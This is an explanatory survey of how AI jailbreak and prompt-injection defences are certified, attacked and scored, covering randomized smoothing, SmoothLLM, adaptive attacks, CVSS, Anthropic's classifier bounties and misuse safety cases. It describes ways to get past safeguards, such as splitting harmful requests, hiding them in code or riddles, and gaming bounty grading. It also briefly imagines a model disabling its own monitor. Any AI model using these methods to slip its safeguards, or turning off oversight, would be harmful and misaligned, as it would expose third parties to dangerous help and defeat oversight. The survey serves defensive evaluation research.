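Only the first row resembles the standard test. Attackers may prefer a subtle change, but they can usually try an obvious one if that fails. Researchers often gave the example of a stop sign altered so slightly that only a self-driving car would misread it. A vandal could more easily knock the sign over or cover it, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Norms are also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change under any of these norms.

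Gilmer and colleagues tested this argument on the best available defence for the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. The defence had withstood many attacks that stayed within its limit, but it failed every time they changed only the background and left the digit legible. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also defeated it, after a median of six attempts and without any knowledge of the model.

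All the defended classifiers that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed made some mistakes on ordinary images, so an attacker could submit unaltered pictures until one worked. Many of the defences increased these mistakes, which made this attack easier. A defence can therefore improve a classifier's robustness score while making it less secure against attackers who ignore the limit. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, put less weight on the number of errors than on whether attackers can easily find and repeat them. Gilmer and colleagues accept that small changes may be worth studying for scientific reasons, but they object to presenting the results as security.

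### Certified robustness

The standard test can overstate robustness even against small changes. For most large classifiers, finding the exact worst change within the limit is too hard, so evaluators rely on an approximate search. If the search misses a successful attack, they wrongly count the classifier as resisting it. *Certified robustness* avoids this problem because it is a proof that no change within the limit alters the classifier's decision.

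Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved such a guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) for a method that works with classifiers of any size. The system makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies every copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the original image has little effect on the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot change the result when a clear majority of copies receive the same label.

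Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The result cannot change as long as the L2 norm of the attacker's change is less than:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) about −1.28:

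R ≈ 0.25 × (1.2816 + 1.2816) ≈ 0.64

With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, this radius covers a change of about 163 of the 255 brightness levels to one value, or about 5 levels to each of 1,000 values. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values, and brightening all of them by one level gives a distance of about 1.5, well outside the radius. The certificate does not cover this change, even though nobody would notice it and the classifier would probably still be right.

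Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about how the underlying classifier works, and they prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without further assumptions. In practice the evaluator estimates pA and pB from samples, so the guarantee holds with a high probability, which the evaluator chooses. A certified label stays the same within the radius but may be wrong, so they report *certified accuracy*, the share of images whose label is both correct and certified. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it was 49 per cent at a radius of 0.5 and 12 per cent at a radius of 3. The classifier used for the larger radius needed more noise, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 44 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the classifier used for the smaller radius.

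### Certificates for language models

Limiting how much an attacker can change the input makes sense for images because the right answer depends on the image. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog and the classifier answers "dog", it has not been fooled. Rando and colleagues point out that with jailbreaks, a harmful reply is unacceptable whatever the prompt was. The attacker need not start from a particular prompt or stay close to it. Anyone who offers a certificate for a language model therefore has to choose which prompts it covers.

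Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, chose harmful requests to which an attacker has added a limited number of tokens. Their method, *erase-and-check*, uses a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. In the simplest version, the system checks the whole prompt, removes the last token and checks again, and continues until it has removed d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. Suppose that the filter flags a plain request and an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end. One of the shortened versions is then the plain request itself, so the system has to reject the prompt. This gives the guarantee:

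share of attacked requests rejected ≥ share of plain requests flagged

With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the certified accuracy was 92 per cent on AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. This figure is the filter's accuracy on the plain requests, so Kumar and colleagues could calculate it without running any attacks. The guarantee is still useful because it covers every ending of up to d tokens, including those that nobody has invented yet. But it does not cover the 8 per cent of plain requests that the filter missed, or endings of more than d tokens. It also does not cover a request that the attacker has translated or rewritten as a story, unless the filter recognises the new version.

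More general versions of the method cover tokens inserted in the middle of a request or scattered through it. Checking for scattered tokens is slow because the system has to try every combination of tokens it could remove. With a limit of just six tokens, the check took 28 seconds per prompt, even with a small, fast filter.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts randomized smoothing to prompts. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and runs the model on each copy. It then returns a reply that agrees with the majority, so if most of the copies fail to jailbreak the model, the user gets a harmless reply. The defense works well against prompt endings found by automated search, such as those from GCG, which tend to stop working after a few characters change.

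The certificate turns this tendency into an assumption. It applies to an added ending that is *k-unstable*, which means that the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the ending's characters change. Robey and colleagues use this assumption to calculate α, the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The probability that the defence succeeds is then the chance that at least half of the copies fail:

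Pr[defence succeeds] = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

With ten copies and an α of 0.8, the defence succeeds 99.4 per cent of the time. If α is only 0.4, it succeeds 37 per cent of the time, slightly less often than with a single altered copy. The vote therefore helps only against attacks that random typing errors would usually stop. A persuasive story can still work with many such errors in it. In the experiments, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1 per cent but only halved the rate for the rephrasing attack PAIR on Vicuna and GPT-4.

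Even for GCG, the assumption rarely holds exactly, according to Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*. They changed increasing numbers of characters and found that the attack success rate declined gradually instead of dropping to zero. In one test on Llama 2, this curve fitted the results:

success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

After six changes to the prompt, the attack still succeeds about 4 per cent of the time, and on this curve the rate never falls below 1.3 per cent. Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the original assumption with one that lets a small share of altered copies succeed, and they estimate that share from attack data. This is more realistic, but it makes the guarantee depend on the attacks they measured, which were GCG and PAIR on two models with seven billion parameters each. They also assumed that the attacker does not adapt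 to the defence. The resulting certificate therefore doesn't show how well the safeguard will work against a new kind of jailbreak.

### The 2026 certificates

A newer defence also promises a guarantee. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a step that turns each disrupted copy back into normal text before the model reads it. For the defence to succeed with probability at least 1 − ε, their theorem requires:

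α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N))

With ten copies and a target of 95 per cent, α has to be at least 0.89, so the guarantee applies only to prompts for which the model already refuses at least 89 per cent of the altered copies. The theorem does not specify which attacks meet this condition, and some clearly do not. AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that combines several jailbreak strategies, succeeded 80 per cent of the time on an undefended Vicuna model, 38 per cent against the best version of the new defence, 52 per cent against SmoothLLM and 37 per cent against erase-and-check. These results do not refute any of the theorems, but they show that successful attacks often fall outside the theorems' conditions.

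Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, offer what they call a deterministic certificate against a limited number of changed tokens. The system repeatedly hides a random selection of the prompt's tokens and takes a vote over the results. The certificate depends on the winning margin and on ρ, the probability that all the changed tokens are hidden. The theorem requires a margin above 1 − 2ρ, but the threshold derived in its proof is 2 − 2ρ.

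At the recommended setting, 70 per cent of the tokens stay visible, so ρ is 0.3 if the attacker changes one token. The proof then requires a margin of more than 1.4, but the margin is a difference between two probabilities and can't exceed 1. The proof therefore doesn't support a certificate for even one changed token at this setting. The error doesn't affect the low success rates that Cheng and colleagues report for several attacks, but those results are evidence about the attacks tested and don't guarantee robustness to others.

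### Attacks designed for the defence

Most safeguards have no certificate, so their developers can only attack them and report the results. Earlier research on image classifiers showed that such results can mislead. Gilmer and colleagues recount that, by 2018, three papers had together found 18 published defences to be weaker than first reported. One of those papers, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describes defences that made gradients useless to the usual search for images that fool the classifier. The search failed, but such images still existed, and attackers who adapted their methods could find them.

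Gilmer and colleagues describe a warning sign of a poor evaluation that they call "hardness inversion", in which a defence appears to do better against a more powerful attacker. A more powerful attacker can always copy a weaker one, so the evaluator must have failed to find the best attack.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in defences for language models. Developers were testing them with fixed lists of old attack prompts, or with general-purpose attacks that used little computing power. The researchers attacked 12 defences, choosing attacks likely to work against each one. Their automated attacks generated prompts, scored them against the defended system, and used the best ones to produce better prompts. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences.

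Most of the defences target *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email. Two of them, RPO and circuit breaking, mainly target jailbreaks. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. These are the results of the automated adaptive attacks:

| Type of defence | Defence | Result of adaptive attack |
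|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Success rate over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training against attacks | Circuit breaking | 100% |
| | StruQ | Success in every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Test hidden from the attacker | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
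| | Data Sentinel | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |

Some of these defences had looked excellent against a fixed list of attacks. Standard attacks from a public benchmark succeeded 2 per cent of the time against MetaSecAlign, and as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Circuit breaking had also done well in O'Brien and colleagues' tests with worked examples, but those tests did not reveal that an adaptive attack could succeed every time.

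On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. An evaluator who relies on automated attacks can therefore miss serious weaknesses. The comparison does not show that a typical person is better than the search, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it.

Nasr and colleagues gave attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much computing that would take. Against the detectors, the automated attacker also saw a confidence score after each attempt, which a real attacker might not. A defence that fails under these conditions may still stop people with less skill, information or patience. Nasr and colleagues make this point about detectors, which they consider useful but limited. The benchmarks also varied, so the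 table should not be read as a ranking.

The results are strong evidence that a low success rate on a fixed list of attacks does not show general robustness. Developers can tune a defence to a public list, and attackers can use attacks that are not on it. A failed adaptive attack is better evidence, although Nasr and colleagues stress that it can never prove a defence robust. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the attackers tried and what they knew about the defence.

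### Disagreement about progress

Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them, is in a worse position than when it dealt with images. After a decade of work, researchers still have no reliable defence against small changes to images. Language models pose problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. A prompt can be anything, gradients are less helpful for finding attacks on text, and companies update their models without saying so, which makes results hard to reproduce. The paper's title says that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress", but in the text they warn only that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress".

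The paper also presents several opposing views, including that researchers are now working on the right problem. Bounded changes to images were artificial, but they were hard enough to drive progress. Researchers could have set similar limits for language models, such as a fixed number of added tokens, but mostly chose to study attackers without limits. On this view, the work looks less orderly because it is closer to real security. Rando and colleagues reply that researchers who cannot solve a well-defined problem have little hope of solving a vague one. They would like each paper to state whether it aims to expose a real weakness or to advance scientific understanding, and to use formal, limited problems for the latter. Advancing understanding seems a sensible use for the certificates above, as long as nobody presents them as proof that a chatbot is safe.

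Another view is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than errors in image classification. A classifier must output "guacamole" for images of guacamole but not for images of cats, whereas a chatbot that must never explain how to build a bomb can block the explanation in every context. But recognising every form the explanation might take is difficult, because an attacker can split a request into harmless-looking questions, as Glukhov and colleagues showed.

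Others argue that several imperfect safeguards may be enough together. If two filters each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent of attacks will get past both. But an attacker can search for prompts that fool both filters at once, so the mistakes may not be independent. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined. Layers that limit the attacker in other ways could be more valuable. For example, closing an account after the first suspicious request makes it much harder to search by trial and error. Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems have protected users, but worry that the systems' complexity and secrecy keep outsiders from testing them properly.

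Newer models seem harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues concede that this may be generally true, but say it mostly reflects progress on average cases, with barely any improvement in the worst case.

### Average-case and worst-case claims

An *average-case* claim is about how often a safeguard fails on the inputs that it is likely to receive. A *worst-case* claim is that it does not fail on any input within a stated set:

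average-case risk = Pr[failure], for inputs drawn from a distribution D

worst-case claim: no failure for any input in a set S

In the standard image test, the attacker looks for the worst change to each image, but the score is an average over images. A classifier with a robust error of 5 per cent still fails under attack on one image in 20, and an attacker who can choose the image will choose one of those.

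Evaluators can support an average-case claim by testing a random sample of attacks. If a safeguard stops all 300 attacks drawn at random from those that a company has received, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate for such attacks is below about 1 per cent. This assumes that future attacks will come from the same mix. If someone publishes a working jailbreak, many people may start to use it, and the old estimate will no longer apply.

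The average also depends on how many of the inputs are attacks. If attackers send a share p of them, the overall error rate is:

overall error = (1 − p) × ordinary error + p × error under attack

Gilmer and colleagues calculated when a hardened image classifier is worth using. The hardened classifier made more mistakes on ordinary images than an undefended one, so it was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. A developer who knows roughly how common attacks are can use the same calculation to decide whether a safeguard does more good than harm.

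Average-case evidence suits harms that are limited each time but add up over many uses, such as bad advice to ordinary users, or misuse like spam and harassment. Gilmer and colleagues praise an early spam filter that handled deliberately misspelled words, because spammers actually used that trick. The filter didn't need to be perfect, since reducing spam was worthwhile in itself. Developers still have to remeasure a safeguard's failure rate as attackers change their methods.

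A claim that a model will not help anyone carry out a mass-casualty attack needs worst-case evidence, since a single success could be catastrophic and the attacker will look for the weakest point. A developer can still limit the claim to attackers with a given level of skill, a certain number of queries and no access to the model's parameters. Adaptive attacks can test this limited claim but cannot prove it. For an open-weight model, the attacks considered have to include further training as well as prompts, and the developer can't withdraw the model if someone later finds an attack that works.

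The kind of evidence needed about harmful conduct by the model itself depends on how serious the conduct is. For minor mistakes, the rate in normal use is the right measure. For a serious act, such as disabling the system that monitors the model, even a very low rate may be too high if the model runs often enough. At one failure per 100 million tasks, a model that carries out a billion tasks would be expected to fail about ten times. To rule out such an act, a developer would need evidence about every situation the model might encounter, including rare ones that no attacker has arranged.

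## Can vulnerability scores, bug bounties and time-to-break figures measure safety?

When someone gets past a safeguard, the developer needs to know how serious the weakness is and how much work it would take to find another. Software companies answer these questions with severity scores, bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws) and records of how long skilled testers take to break in. AI companies and governments now use all three for language models.

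These measures suit ordinary software because a flaw is usually a distinct mistake in the code. Others can reproduce it by following the same steps, and the vendor can correct it. The main victim is the organisation that runs the software, so it has good reason to pay for reports and install the fix. No single line of code causes a jailbreak, however, and a prompt that works once may fail the next time. Retraining may stop one version of an attack but not another, and the people harmed may have no connection with the company or the user.

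### How CVSS scores a flaw

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit, owns the system and publishes its rules. Analysts calculate a *base score* from features of the flaw that stay the same over time and across users. They can then adjust it, for example when the vendor releases a patch.

The base score has two parts. *Exploitability* depends on how remotely the attacker can act, whether success depends on conditions outside their control, what privileges they need, and whether another person has to do something, such as open a file. *Impact* depends on the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), and analysts rate each loss as none, low or high. For a flaw that affects only the vulnerable system, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* combine these ratings as follows:

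impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction

base score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

If the impact is zero, the base score is zero, however easy the attack is.

Suppose a jailbreak gets a public chatbot to give useful advice on making a weapon. The attacker has not read anyone's private data or altered any files, and the chatbot still works for everyone else. An analyst who applies the definitions strictly would record no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, so the jailbreak's vulnerability score would be 0.

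Another analyst might call it a low loss of integrity, because the chatbot did something its owner had forbidden. CVSS gives a low loss a value of 0.22. The attack works over the internet (0.85), is easy to repeat (0.77), and needs no privileges (0.85) or help from another person (0.85):

impact = 6.42 × 0.22 ≈ 1.412

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.887

base score ≈ 5.299, rounded up to 5.3

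According to FIRST's *User Guide* (2019), merchants who process credit cards must show that none of their systems has a flaw scored 4.0 or higher. A shop with this chatbot would meet this requirement under the first analyst's score of 0 but not under the second's score of 5.3.

Neither number reflects the danger to third parties. A jailbreak that makes the chatbot write an obscene limerick would also score 0 or 5.3, for the same reasons. Even if the analyst rated the loss of integrity high, the score would rise only to 7.5, the same as FIRST's guide gives a web server that reveals its administrator's password.

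FIRST's own guide to CVSS says that the base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. The specification places threats to life or property outside the system's scope, and the guide says that "users are not considered components" when an analyst decides which systems a flaw affects. The formula does well within its own field. NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* compared it with scoring systems that fully match the CVSS maintainers' recorded opinions about software flaws, and found an average difference of 0.13 points.

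Security specialists had noticed the problem before anyone applied CVSS to chatbots. SecurityWeek reported that people who protect hospitals and industrial plants had long complained that the scores could mislead because they left out relevant factors. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) now lists safety among the "supplemental" metrics, which analysts report alongside the score without changing it. Organisations can also account for physical danger when they adjust a score to their own circumstances, but the published base score still omits it.

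CVSS remains useful when an attack on an AI system causes the kind of loss that CVSS was designed to rate. If a prompt injection makes an AI assistant send its owner's files to a stranger, the owner has lost confidentiality, and an analyst can score the flaw in the usual way.

### CVSS for language models and agents

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applied CVSS to eight jailbreaks that need no access to the model's parameters. Three language models assessed the attacks, and their ratings of each attack's technical impact differed somewhat. The scores ranged from 5.4 to 8.2, and the paper describes the impact on confidentiality and integrity as low to moderate.

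Three of the eight scores do not match the ratings printed beside them. Under the version 3.1 equations, those ratings give 5.8 for the two attacks listed at 7.2, and 3.7 for the one listed at 5.4. Correcting the scores would not make them better measures of danger, because none of the ratings reflects what the attacker asked for. The study is more useful as evidence that assessors have to stretch the definitions to score a jailbreak at all, since all eight ratings include some loss of confidentiality.

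OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, has proposed an extension for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. Version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The assessor starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score and rates ten features of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1. These include how far it can act without human approval, how powerful its tools are, and whether it can modify itself. The formula is:

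AIVSS = [base + (10 − base) × (sum of features / 10) × threat multiplier] × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown that an attack works, and 0.5 if no attack is known. The mitigation factor runs from 1 for weak or absent safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gives malicious instructions to an agent that can write and run code inside a company. The flaw's base score is 9.4 and the agent's features add up to 9, so with a threat multiplier of 0.97, the score rises to 9.9.

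The extension makes sense for this kind of attack, because the same flaw can do more damage in an agent that acts by itself. It does not help with the weapons advice, because the new score depends on what the agent can do and still leaves out how dangerous the answer is. Suppose again that the base score is 0. In a simple chatbot whose features add up to 2, the jailbreak would score 1.9, or "low". In an agent whose features add up to 9, it would score 8.7, or "high", even if the attacker obtained only the limerick.

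The mitigation factor also limits what the score can show about safeguards, because even the best safeguard lowers the score by only a third, whether it stops half of attackers or all but one in a million. OWASP calls this 0.67 floor provisional and says it came from the designers' judgement. It also warns against averaging scores, because the step from 5 to 6 does not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10.

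### Anthropic's bounty

A severity scale for jailbreaks can instead measure how many dangerous questions an attack gets a model to answer, and in how much detail. Anthropic used such a scale in a bug bounty for its *Constitutional Classifiers*, separate models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. They are trained on data that other language models generate by following a written list (the "constitution") of what to allow and forbid.

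*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty in which Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each question, the researchers listed the key points in answers from a model without safeguards. A participant's answer counted if it covered at least half as many of these points as the unprotected model's answers did on average.

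None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at that level, although nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five. From usage logs, they estimated a total effort of 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The often-quoted "over 3,000 hours" comes from the lower end of this range. The researchers checked the logs against participants' self-reported hours, and acknowledge that this may have inflated the estimate.

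The result applies to a version that Anthropic could not have sold, because it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. An improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and blocked over 95 per cent of a set of jailbreak attempts, but the bounty's participants never attacked it. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a newer version. It reported that within five days, after an estimated 3,700 hours of collective effort, four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

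The scoring also introduced errors. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants had mostly exploited the grading instead of beating the classifiers. Some reworded a dangerous question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to mention many of the key points. The bounty may therefore have overstated how much dangerous help participants obtained. It may also have understated what they could have obtained, because an answer with half the detail earned the full reward.

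### The 2026 classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further bounties on four systems. The oldest checks inputs and outputs separately. The second uses an *exchange classifier*, which reads each reply together with the prompt, so an attacker cannot hide a dangerous answer in a code that only the prompt explains. The third saves money by sending only suspicious exchanges to its more expensive classifier. The fourth, built for Anthropic's products, uses the chatbot's internal activations for its first check. It refused only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic.

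The researchers now used eight questions, and they counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 4 |
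| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Two-stage check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0 |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but would reveal one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. The tests also differed, because the researchers replaced four of the questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems, and the classifiers did not all protect the same chatbot. A rate per query also depends on how people attack. Someone who sends thousands of automated variations uses far more queries to find a weakness than someone who thinks carefully about each prompt, so automation can make a system look safer.

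The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production system depends on how "universal" is defined. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on most of the target questions, but in their results they require answers to all eight. The one high-risk attack on the production system got answers to more than five, so it arguably meets the looser definition.

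A bounty also finds only the weaknesses its participants can find. No participant got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions, but a footnote says that experts outside the bounty discovered universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bug bounties still work well for finding weaknesses to fix, which is what software companies use them for. Earlier testing had shown that attackers could scatter a request through long computer code or disguise the answer in riddles, and the researchers designed the exchange classifier in response.

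### From hours to a rate

An example shows how little a clean record of 3,000 hours guarantees. Suppose that testers succeed at a constant rate of λ per hour, independently of one another. The chance that they have no success in 3,000 hours is:

Pr[no success] = e^(−3,000λ)

This chance is about 5 per cent when λ is 0.001. The evaluator can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about one success per 1,000 hours, but cannot rule out a rate close to that. If real attackers spend 100,000 hours on the system, they could achieve up to 100 successes:

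100,000 hours × 1 success per 1,000 hours = 100 successes

Even this limit holds only if the testers resemble real attackers. Anthropic selected its participants partly for their ethical judgement, and many had experience attacking language models. Ordinary criminals might be less skilled, making the real rate lower. A well-funded group might be more skilled or patient, and anyone who could sell a jailbreak for more than the reward would have little reason to report it.

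The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. In the first bounty, 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours in total, an average of about 26 hours each. In the later bounties, attacks that got answers to all eight questions took an average of 27 hours on the oldest system and 100 hours on the exchange classifier. Many people in the first bounty may therefore have stopped before they had done enough work to succeed, so their combined hours are weak evidence about one person who keeps trying for six months.

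The time a successful tester reports differs from the effort per success. On the production system, the person who found the high-risk vulnerability reported 30 hours of work, while all participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. The 30-hour figure leaves out the work of everyone who failed. The 1,736-hour figure is closer to what a randomly chosen attacker would face, but it is very uncertain because it is based on only one success.

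### Ten minutes or seven hours

Governments use time-to-break figures too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading developers' safeguards and found universal jailbreaks for every system, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer forbidden questions about biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second.

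The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this "a roughly 40-fold improvement". The arithmetic is right, but the figure compares how long an expert worked in one test of each system, and does not mean that the risk of misuse is 40 times lower. The expert spent the 10-minute test finding and applying a jailbreak that was already public, but had to invent one in the other test, so the two times measure different tasks.

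Time-to-break figures also depend on the topic tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of AISI, gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Safeguards for open-weight models were about 15 times easier to defeat than those for closed systems. A developer could truthfully report the longest of these times and leave readers thinking it applied to everything the model might do.

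Like an attack success rate, AISI's measure does not record whether an answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Still, a rise from minutes to hours is progress. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack, and many people would give up. It also argues that good safeguards on the most capable systems can give society time to prepare before the same abilities become cheap and widely available.

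### Shared jailbreaks and patched models

A jailbreak that is hard to find can still be easy to use. If an expert spends 100 hours finding a universal jailbreak and gives it to 1,000 people, that averages six minutes of work per recipient. Once the jailbreak is shared, the time it took to find matters much less than how quickly the developer learns about it and blocks it.

When a software vendor releases a patch for a flaw, anyone who installs it is protected against that flaw. CVSS accounts for this by lowering the adjusted score once an official patch exists. Developers of language models also speak of patching a jailbreak, but they usually mean adding examples of it to the training data of the model or its classifiers. This should stop the same prompt and similar ones, but it may not stop a version that is in another language or hides the request differently.

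A claim that a developer has patched a jailbreak needs more evidence than a failed attempt to repeat the original attack. An evaluator could ask people who did not work on the fix to adapt the attack, try each version several times, and check whether the model now refuses harmless requests that look similar. AISI notes that even a thorough patch cannot reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

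### Turning red-team effort into an estimate of risk

Time-to-break figures would be more informative if evaluators could relate them to how much harm a safeguard prevents. Sharma and colleagues made a rough attempt to do this. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assumed that an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting such an answer at each step of a process. If ten independent steps all need full detail, the chance of getting through is 0.6¹⁰, about 0.6 per cent. But the steps are unlikely to be equally hard, and an attacker who gets stuck on one can try again or look for the answer elsewhere.

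*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a much fuller method. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, a hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant does not raise the expected harm from one kind of misuse above a chosen threshold. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000, who would have to work for at least two weeks to have any chance of causing large-scale harm.

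The developer first asks experts to write a set of requests that such a person would need to make. A red team then tries to get useful answers to them from the protected assistant, and the developer records how many requests each tester has gotten answered after each hour of work. Constant account bans would slow the testers and make the results erratic, so the developer leaves their accounts open and adds the time they would have lost to each ban. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

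The next step is to work out how this delay would affect a novice's chance of success. Let Q be the number of requests that a novice makes per day without safeguards, and E(r) the extra time needed to get r requests past them. If p_pre(t) is the chance of success after t days with an unprotected assistant, and p_post(t) the chance with a protected one, then:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

For example, suppose a novice makes ten requests a day and has a 5 per cent chance of success after 200 requests, or 20 days. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice needs 60 days to reach the same 5 per cent chance, and a novice who gives up after a month never reaches it.

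Experts also estimate how many people attempt the misuse each year (a), the average damage from a success (D), and how long people are willing to keep trying, which has the distribution f(t). The expected damage per year with the protected assistant is:

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The developer repeats the calculation for a world without the assistant, using p_none(t), the chance of success without AI help. (The paper prints p_pre in this formula, but by its own definitions the term should be p_none.) The *uplift* is the difference between the two results, R_post − R_none. R_none provides a baseline, which CVSS scores, bounties and time-to-break figures all lack.

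The table shows a calculation with invented figures, in which ten people a year attempt the misuse and each success causes $1 billion of damage.

| Situation | Average chance of success | Expected damage per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0.1% | $10 million | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | $200 million | $190 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.3% | $30 million | $20 million |

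The developer releases the assistant only if the uplift is below the threshold. After release, the red team keeps searching for weaknesses and monitors social media and black markets for jailbreaks. If the estimated uplift approaches the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly making the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold because novices needed a long time to carry out an attempt, so responding within a month would be soon enough.

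### The weakest inputs

The red team cannot measure the number of misuse attempts, the damage from a success or the time that people would invest, and these are the hardest numbers to obtain. Experts have little evidence for them because few people have ever attempted the worst kinds of misuse. The harm estimate multiplies the first two, so if both are ten times too low, the estimate is a hundred times too low. Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and accept that some of its assumptions are false, though they argue that a developer can choose conservative values.

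Comparing the protected and unprotected assistant is more reliable, because the number of attempts and the amount of damage cancel out. In the invented example, the safeguards remove $170 million of the $190 million uplift, or about 89 per cent. That share would be the same with 100 attempts a year or with damage of $10 billion. The share still depends on the estimated chances of success, and it cannot show whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

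The main calculation treats attempts as independent, but a published jailbreak would help every attacker at once. In the example, this could raise the uplift from $20 million towards $190 million. The simulation allows for this, but assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people make an attempt. News of an easy method might well attract more people, and the risk would then pass the threshold sooner.

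The argument also depends on the choice of requests and attackers. Novices in the model ask the same questions in the same order with or without safeguards, although a real person might skip a blocked question and find the answer in a textbook. The threat model excludes trained scientists, organised groups, and harms that take only a few requests or a few days. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a developer probably could not respond quickly enough to fast-moving harms, and they leave that problem open. They also warn that combining many conservative assumptions can exaggerate the risk and burden companies unnecessarily.

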